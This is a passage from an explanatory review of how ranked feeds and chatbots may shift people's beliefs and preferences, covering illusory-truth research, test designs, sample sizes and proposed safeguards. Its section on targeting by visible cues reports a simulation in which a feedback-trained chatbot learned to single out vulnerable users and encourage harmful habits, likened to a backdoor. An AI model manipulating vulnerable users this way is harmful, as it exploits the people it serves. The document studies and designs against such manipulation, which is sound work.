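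Following a new account changes what a person sees later, so it could renew a belief or opinion that would otherwise fade. If so, the follows that result from ranking would outlast any single change of mind it causes, but the experiment did not test whether people's views would have faded without the new accounts.

### Whether susceptibility can be measured

A system could in principle show repeated claims mainly to the people most influenced by repetition. This would work only if people differ in susceptibility, the differences last, and the system can detect them.

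Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, reanalysed 32 studies to find out how well such experiments measure individuals. One person's score is the average rating of repeated statements minus the average rating of new ones. Scores differ between people partly because repetition really affects them differently, and partly because ratings vary from one statement to the next for unrelated reasons. The signal-to-noise ratio *s* is the standard deviation of the real differences between people, divided by the standard deviation of one person's ratings from statement to statement. It determines the reliability of the scores:

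reliability = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + 2 ÷ *L*)

Here *L* is the number of repeated statements each person rates, along with *L* new ones. Reliability is the correlation between people's scores and the scores they would get if they took the same experiment again without having changed. It is 1 for perfect measurement and 0 for pure noise.

The ratio ranged from 0.03 to 0.81, with a median of 0.41. At the median, 20 statements of each kind give a reliability of 0.63, and 36 give 0.75. The median ratio is better than in many laboratory tasks, such as the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a printed colour word and the ratio is typically around 0.10.

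The median ratio was 0.04 when participants had judged the truth of the statements at first exposure, and 0.44 when they had not. Obscure trivia gave the highest ratios, and Zajdler and Schnuerch consider fake news headlines less suitable. Susceptibility is therefore easiest to measure with statements unlike those in a news feed.

Delay also mattered. The next table uses Zajdler and Schnuerch's analysis of the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. The last column is calculated using the formula.

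| Delay before the test | Real differences between people | Noise in one person's ratings | Ratio | Statements of each kind needed for a reliability of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 21 |
| 1 day | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 67 |
| 1 week | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.08 | About 940 |
| 1 month | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.04 | About 3,750 |

Differences between people in the size of the effect shrank faster than the average effect. On the original seven-point scale, the standard deviation across people fell from about 0.9 points to 0.1 within a week, while the average effect fell from 0.68 to 0.27. After a week, the remaining effect was small and similar for nearly everyone, so a system would gain little by choosing whom to target.

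### Whether susceptibility is a stable trait

A trait can be measured reliably without being stable. A thermometer can accurately measure a fever that is gone a week later. Zajdler and Schnuerch therefore treat stability as a separate question, and the evidence on it conflicts.

Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, tested 166 people twice, about a week apart, with different statements each time. The truth effect appeared on average in both sessions, but people's scores in one session were almost unrelated to their scores in the other (correlation 0.04, interval −0.11 to 0.19). Calculating the scores another way raised the correlation only to 0.16. Stability was also very low in a second experiment with 116 students.

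The scores may have been too noisy. When Calio and colleagues split each person's ratings from a single session into two halves, the halves were barely correlated either (between −0.15 and 0.11). Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that 20 statements of each kind were too few. But even with that few, the halves should have correlated at about 0.46 at the median signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio in this experiment must have been unusually low, even though participants sorted the statements by topic and took the test after a short delay, as Zajdler and Schnuerch recommend.

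De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected far more data from each person. Their 543 participants each made 200 truth judgements in five sessions over 33 days. Differences in susceptibility were stable over that time, and people's preference for information that is easy to process predicted them modestly. In the 2026 revision, many people had stable effects close to zero and relatively few had large ones.

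This preprint is better evidence on stability than the experiments by Calio and colleagues, whose scores were too noisy to reveal a stable trait even if one existed. Susceptibility probably has a lasting component, but measuring it takes many judgements.

Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes some people more sceptical of a statement. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder examined eight data sets in *The truth revisited* (2020) and concluded that a minority of people reliably rated repeated statements as less true. De Keersmaecker and colleagues found no stable reversals of the usual effect, and Zajdler and Schnuerch now assume that repetition does not truly lower anyone's belief.

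Personal traits and people's own predictions have not been good guides to how susceptible someone is to the illusory truth effect. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe conflicting results for age and for how much people enjoy thinking, and a series of large experiments found no link with cognitive ability. In an experiment in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, participants' predictions of how much repetition would influence them were not significantly related to their actual scores. They also thought repetition influenced other people more than themselves.

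A large platform has an advantage over a laboratory because it can record thousands of responses from a single user. But these responses are clicks and viewing times, so they would show which users respond to repeated items but not which users believe them.

### Targeting by visible cues

The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation identified the vulnerable 2% of users from cues in the conversation, without measuring anyone's susceptibility. Training combines the ratings of everyone who shares a cue, so the noise in individual ratings largely averages out. One rating from each of a thousand users can be enough to learn what works on their group, even though each rating is very weak evidence about the user who gave it.

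The tactic requires a cue that predicts which users will give exploitable ratings. Williams and colleagues built such a cue into their simulation, but real cues may be much weaker. For the illusory truth effect, the conflicting results on personality suggest that a system would have few useful cues to who is susceptible. A wish for approval is easier to detect because users often state it. Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to go back to a harmful habit has revealed which answer they hope for.

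Personal memory could make such targeting even narrower. Williams and colleagues warn that users might, even by accident, train a model through their feedback to behave harmfully only towards people with their profile. They compare this to a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

Targeting users through visible cues therefore looks more feasible than through a measured bias. But the evidence that visible cues work comes from simulated users, while the evidence that susceptibility is hard to measure comes from people.

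### Extreme or predictable tastes

Critics often claim that engagement-based systems push people towards extreme tastes, or towards tastes that make them easier to predict. These are different outcomes, since someone who watches only gardening videos is predictable without having extreme tastes.

The evidence for the claim about predictability comes from simulations. Carroll and colleagues' recommender moved simulated users to preferences that made their choices more consistent, but the researchers had decided in advance which preferences would have that effect. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the audience usually ended up consisting of one type of user, but the simulation assumed that showing people a topic always increases their interest in it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a ranked feed makes real people's choices easier to predict.

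Carroll and colleagues' simulation can't test the claim about extremes because it represents preferences as points on a circle, which has no ends. Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisan users became more one-sided in their clicks, but only because the simulation assumed that opposing posts provoke people. Under different assumptions, one of Curmei and colleagues' recommenders led users around the whole range of content instead of settling them at one end.

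Studies of people give only limited support to the claim about extremes. Twitter's ranked timeline contained more strongly partisan posts than the chronological one, but this finding is about what the system selected, not how readers changed. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and an imitation of YouTube found little or no political effect. Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see mostly content they agree with. On X, average opinion became more conservative, which is different from people moving towards both ends of the scale. The stronger effect among loyal Trump supporters comes closest to a shift towards an extreme, but it concerns a single topic.

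## Testing for these shifts and designing against them

A company can't detect a harmful shift from engagement metrics alone, because harmless shifts can raise the same metrics and some harmful shifts don't change them.

Companies also find it hard to infer what interests people without asking them. Meta asked users of Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos, how well the videos matched their interests, and compared their answers with the guesses from its existing rules. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that only 48.3% of the matches those rules identified were correct.

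A survey like this can reveal a mismatch at one moment, but not whether the feed has changed anyone. That takes an experiment.

### A test plan

A company could test a feed as follows:

1. It writes down in advance which beliefs and preferences it will measure, how large a shift it would tolerate and which groups of users it will analyse separately.
2. It assigns users at random to the feed under test or to a comparison feed, and keeps them there for several months.
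3. It asks both groups the same questions at the start, during the test and at the end.
4. It then gives everyone the same feed and repeats the questions some weeks later.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one measures the effect of ranking as a whole, including any change in topics and sources. Isolating the effect of repetition would require a comparison feed that ranks posts in the same way but shows each claim less often.

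The questions should cover beliefs and stated preferences separately, for example by asking whether a claim is true and whether the user wants more posts about it. But asking whether a claim is true also exposes people to it and makes them think about its accuracy. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment with 1,000 people. They rated a statement's truth 0.26 points higher on a six-point scale if they had earlier rated it for interest, importance or mood, but there was no detectable rise if they had earlier rated its truth. A survey at the start could therefore protect participants from the effect the company wants to measure. To check for this, the company could ask a random half of each group about a claim at the start, and everyone at the end.

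*Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people's stated preferences depended on the wording and order of the questions, and on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If both groups answer the same questions, most of this influence should cancel out when you compare them.

The follow-up shows whether a shift lasts after its cause is gone, which the experiment on X could not establish for people's attitudes. The company should also record what each group sees during the follow-up. Otherwise it can't tell whether people kept a new opinion on their own or because they now follow accounts that reinforce it.

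It is important to report results for vulnerable users separately because an average can hide serious harm to a few people, as in the chatbot simulation by Williams and colleagues. But these users can be hard to identify. Age is easy to record, but to find out who is lonely or dependent on a chatbot, a company has to collect sensitive information, which it could also use to target them.

### How many people the test needs

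Suppose the company wants to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, slightly less than the shift in attitudes on X. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if there is no shift, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size *d*. If *d* is 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people.

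This calculation assumes that the company uses only the answers from the end of the test, that everyone finishes and stays on their assigned feed, and that people don't influence each other. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Change to the calculation | People in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 1,570 |
| The shift is 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 6,280 |
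| The chance of detecting the shift is 90% instead of 80% | 2,100 |
| Answers at the start correlate at 0.7 with answers at the end, and the analysis uses both | 800 |
| 20% of people drop out | 1,960 |
| 15% of people assigned to the tested feed use the comparison feed instead | 2,170 |
| The company assigns whole circles of 50 friends, whose answers correlate at 0.02 | 3,110 |

The last row matters on a social network, where someone on the comparison feed may hear about a claim from a friend on the tested feed. Assigning whole circles of friends to the same feed reduces this problem, but friends tend to give similar answers, so each extra friend adds less information than a stranger would.

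A large platform could easily recruit this many people, but outside researchers often can't. Only 1,206 participants in the X experiment started on the chronological feed, well below the 3,140 in the basic calculation, although information from the first survey made up for part of the shortfall.

When testing for shifts in vulnerable users, how the company analyses the data matters more than how many people it tests. Suppose vulnerable users make up 2% of all users and shift by 0.5 standard deviations, while nobody else changes. The average shift is then only 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 157,000 people in each group. If the company analyses the vulnerable users separately, it needs only 63 of them in each group. A random sample would need about 3,150 people per group to include that many, so recruiting vulnerable users deliberately would be cheaper.

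A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that a feed is safe. With 1,570 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Neither an estimate of 0.02 nor one of 0.05 would be significant, but only the first would rule out a shift of 0.1.

The company also can't use the formula to decide how large a shift is acceptable. A change of 0.1 in how much people like jazz is harmless, but the same change in their willingness to take prescribed medicine could lead to deaths.

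### Language models as simulated people

Such experiments take months and may expose people to harm, so developers would like to try a feed on simulated users first. Language models learn from human writing and might reproduce human biases without anyone writing rules for them. Griffin and colleagues compare using language models this way to using mice in drug research.

Researchers tested for the illusory truth effect in GPT-3, a model that is now several generations old, by having it simulate 1,000 participants. Each simulated participant rated 32 statements and then another 32, half of which were repeats. GPT-3 had no memory between requests, so the second request listed the earlier ratings. GPT-3 rated statements 0.54 points truer if it had already rated them for interest, importance or mood, compared with 0.26 points in people. As in people, the effect disappeared if the earlier rating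 was also about truth, and repetition did not raise ratings of anything else. The simulation cost about $200, while the human participants' pay would have come to roughly £1,500.

GPT-3 matched the average effect of repetition in people better than it matched their beliefs. For the statement that spiders have exactly six legs, people's average truth rating was 2.0 out of 6, and GPT-3's was 6.0.

Griffin and colleagues also simulated an earlier experiment in which 7,286 people in 15 countries read one of four versions of a news article. The article was less persuasive when it blamed immigrants, which had surprised the original researchers. GPT-3 reproduced this result, but its drop was nearly eight times as large (0.93 points against 0.12 on a seven-point scale).

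Text that blamed politicians or immigrants increased willingness to act more among people who felt economically, socially and politically vulnerable than among other people. Readers simulated with GPT-3 did not show this difference. A developer who relied on them would have overlooked that vulnerable people were more susceptible, and a safety test ought to examine that group separately.

Repetition affects some newer models differently from others. In September 2026, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* reported an experiment in which four models each played a social media user. Each model saw five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in all five. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

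| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The researchers count Gemma's result as an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's result to mere exposure because repetition raised every rating, with importance rising most. Llama's truth ratings rose only slightly, and GPT-5-nano's did not change significantly.

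Differences in the surrounding posts accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements for 24%. Running the same simulation again gave almost identical ratings, even when the researchers turned up the setting that makes a model's answers more random. Repeated runs are therefore a poor substitute for a varied sample of people.

A company that tested a feed on GPT-5-nano would conclude that repetition doesn't affect belief, but the same test on Gemma would show an effect of a whole point. Neither result would show how the feed affects the company's users. All four models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. The models also gave their ratings in the same session as the feeds, so the experiment can't show how an effect fades over weeks.

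Simulated people are still useful for finding problems cheaply. If several models show a harmful shift, that is a good reason to run a careful trial with people, though the company still needs the trial if none does. Before relying on a model even for this first search, the company should check that the model reproduces human results for similar claims, including the differences between groups.

### Prompts to consider accuracy

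Reminding users to think about accuracy, without telling them which claims are false, can reduce the spread of false claims. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two large experiments with such prompts in advertising spaces. A team at Meta ran the Facebook experiment, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed.

The Facebook experiment covered 33 million users over three weeks. Some of them saw prompts in place of an average of 3.2 ordinary advertisements. The prompts included tips for critical thinking and a nine-second video about emotional language. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own software had flagged it.

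The prompts had a small effect on the 6.5% of the sample who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment. In the hour after the first prompt, their chance of sharing any misinformation fell by 2.6% in relative terms. The published figures imply a drop from about 2.19% to 2.14%, or one fewer person sharing misinformation for about every 1,750 who received a prompt. Other sharing did not fall significantly. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect on misinformation sharing.

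More frequent prompts may work for longer. On Twitter, a separate team showed users about three prompts a day for at least eight days, rotating through 50 videos so that people would not start to ignore them. Among active users who had previously shared misinformation, the chance of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. The team counted links to news sites with poor quality ratings as low-quality content, but such links don't always lead to false stories.

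Neither result shows that the prompts changed people's beliefs. In the laboratory, judging a statement's truth at first exposure largely protected people from the illusory truth effect for a day or two, but a prompt in an advertisement is much easier to ignore than a question in an experiment.

The financial cost of accuracy prompts is modest, since they take up some advertising space and reduce other sharing only slightly. The main objection is that they may fail against the false claims that have gained the most belief through repetition. Lin and Pennycook note that accuracy prompts reduce sharing only to the extent that people believe the content is inaccurate. Someone who believes a false claim because of repetition can think carefully about its accuracy and still share it.

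Prompts also leave the ranking system unchanged and put the burden on users. Ceylan and Wood (2026) observe in *From Likes to Trusts* that most proposed remedies for misinformation focus on the people who post, share and consume it. However, prompts avoid disputes over which claims are false, because nobody has to decide that before showing a prompt.

### Limits on repeated claims

A platform could limit how often each user sees the same claim. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains that X already removes duplicate posts, and posts the user has seen, before it scores the rest. To limit repeated claims as well, the system would have to detect when differently worded posts make the same claim.

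Evidence from a related task suggests that current models would struggle. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained people marked passages in 50 news articles that might trigger any of nine cognitive biases in a reader, and a third settled disagreements. Six leading language models then tried to find the same passages. On *F*₁, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), the best model scored 0.22, while the two people scored 0.50 against each other. Giving the models examples improved their scores but did not close the gap.

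These scores cover all nine biases, and finding a repeated claim within one article is different from matching claims across thousands of posts. The study is more relevant to what a limit would affect, because it found passages that could trigger the illusory truth effect, including reworded restatements, in 45 of the 50 articles. News writers routinely restate claims, so a strict limit would affect a lot of legitimate journalism.

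A high limit on how often a claim can be shown would achieve little, because the first few showings have most of the effect. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, which showed statements up to 27 times before people rated them, a limit of nine would have prevented only about 7% of the rise in truth ratings, and a limit of one would have prevented only half.

If the same limit applied to every claim, it would also make true claims less believable. People may need to see a flood warning several times before they believe it and leave. To limit only false claims, the platform or its fact-checkers would have to decide which claims are false, and they could then attach corrections to those. Corrections had a much stronger effect than labels in the pooled laboratory results, though they also repeat the claim.

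The platform would also lose some engagement during major news events, when many people want to read about the same thing. A reasonable compromise might be to limit only the repetition that ranking adds, so that users still see everything posted by the accounts they follow.

### Survey answers in ranking

Meta now uses its survey about Reels to rank videos as well as to check its guesses. It asks the question in randomly chosen sessions, and users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Most users never rate most videos, so Meta trained a small model to predict the answers from the main ranking system's existing predictions. Videos with a high predicted match move up slightly and those with a low one move down.

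| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all guesses that are right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that are right | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that it finds | 45.4% | 66.1% |

In tests with more than 10 million users, Meta used survey answers to help rank content. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are Meta's own figures, but they suggest that a company can act on users' feedback without losing engagement. On Twitter, ranking by stated preferences reduced anger, although it kept posts that attacked the other political side.

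We can learn little from this result about what happens when users' wishes and the company's interests conflict. Meta reports that every use of the survey model it deployed improved user retention, the rate at which people keep coming back. A change that pleased users but made them spend less time on Facebook would be a harder test. Surveys can also focus on retention itself. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, proposes a survey measure of whether people intend to return to the platform for similar content.

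A survey of people's current interests can't show how those interests arose, which is a more basic problem for detecting preference shifts. If a feed has turned a casual football viewer into an obsessive one, football videos will match that person's interests and the survey will record a success. Carroll and colleagues' recommender also looked good when judged by the preferences it had produced. To detect the shift, researchers would have to track people's interests over time, compare them with those of people on another feed, and ask the people whose interests changed whether they are glad of it.

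### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on how far a system may move people's preferences, whatever it would gain by moving them further. The limit uses the gap between two groups:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θ under π, average θ under π₀)

- θ stands for people's preferences at step *t*.
- π is the system under test, and π₀ is a reference system.
- *d* measures the distance between the two averages.

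The system must then satisfy two conditions:

- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*
- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

*B* is the total budget over the whole period, and δ is the limit for any single step. Carroll and colleagues' penalised recommender could in principle produce a larger shift if that brought enough engagement, but a budget rules out exceeding the limit however much engagement would result.

Suppose a company measures interest in gambling content on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets the budget *B* at 0.4 and the limit δ at 0.1. After one week, users of the tested feed score 0.01 higher than users of the reference feed, and the gap grows by 0.01 each week. The weekly gaps add up to 0.36 after eight weeks and 0.45 after nine, so the system exceeds its budget in week nine even though the gap never reaches 0.1. Because the budget applies to the sum of the gaps, a small lasting shift can count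 for as much as a larger temporary one. If the gap had stopped growing at 0.05, it would still have used up the budget after ten weeks.

The paper presents the limit for each step as a way to control the speed of change, but the formula restricts only the size of the gap, so a system could open a gap of 0.1 in a single week. Controlling speed would require a limit on how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

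The formula also compares averages, so opposite shifts cancel out. If a feed moved half its users 0.3 to the left and the other half 0.3 to the right, Δ would be zero even though the audience became polarised. Measuring the distance between the full distributions of preferences would solve this.

To enforce a budget, the company would have to keep some people on the reference system, estimate preferences it can't observe directly and give up engagement whenever the system reached its limit. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper leaves open the values of *B* and δ, the measure of distance and the choice of reference system.

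The strongest objection is that a budget treats good and bad influence alike. Helping someone lose interest in gambling uses as much of the budget as encouraging them to gamble more. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a reference system that doesn't intervene is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve harm, such as addiction or discrimination. Someone must then decide which changes count as improvements. The company has a financial interest in the answer, and a regulator would be judging what citizens ought to want.

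Beliefs allow a clearer standard because they can be false. The paper therefore adds a separate condition that factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences should not, on average, grow over time. A feed that made a false claim more believable could break this condition without changing anyone's preferences. The paper advises caution where the evidence is uncertain.

### Asking users how they want to change

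Users could decide for themselves which shifts are acceptable. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that systems should learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. One person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and another may dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. If a recommender taught the second person to enjoy mushrooms, they would welcome the shift.

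Ashton and Franklin criticise Carroll and colleagues for treating the shifts that occur under random recommendations as natural, because this ignores what users think of the change. They propose that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask that person's permission first. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content before they watch. A system could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it had inferred from recent viewing that someone liked 1970s musicals, that person could say the viewing was an exception.

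The proposal would take up users' time and attention, and it depends on predictions that no platform has shown it can make. A single video usually changes people so little that asking about each one would be pointless, so the system would have to describe the likely effect of months of use.

The most serious objection, which Ashton and Franklin raise themselves, is that a system could first change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with permission. They believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them. A partial safeguard would be to record people's wishes before they start using a feed and to ask again after a break from it.

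A user's consent to a shift also doesn't show that it is good for anyone else. A user might be happy to become more hostile towards a minority, but the people harmed by that hostility would have had no say. Consent is an even weaker justification for shifts in factual beliefs, since wanting to believe a false claim doesn't make it true.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act prohibits only serious manipulation, so many measurable shifts would remain legal. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority must show that an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also show that this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.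 Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require a manipulative technique. It prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines do not treat recommenders as manipulative in themselves. They give personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and users' preferences and controls as an example of lawful persuasion, but they also state that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it. The prohibition could therefore cover a chatbot that learned to encourage vulnerable users' harmful habits, but almost certainly not a feed that made trivia slightly more believable, because nobody could show significant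 harm.
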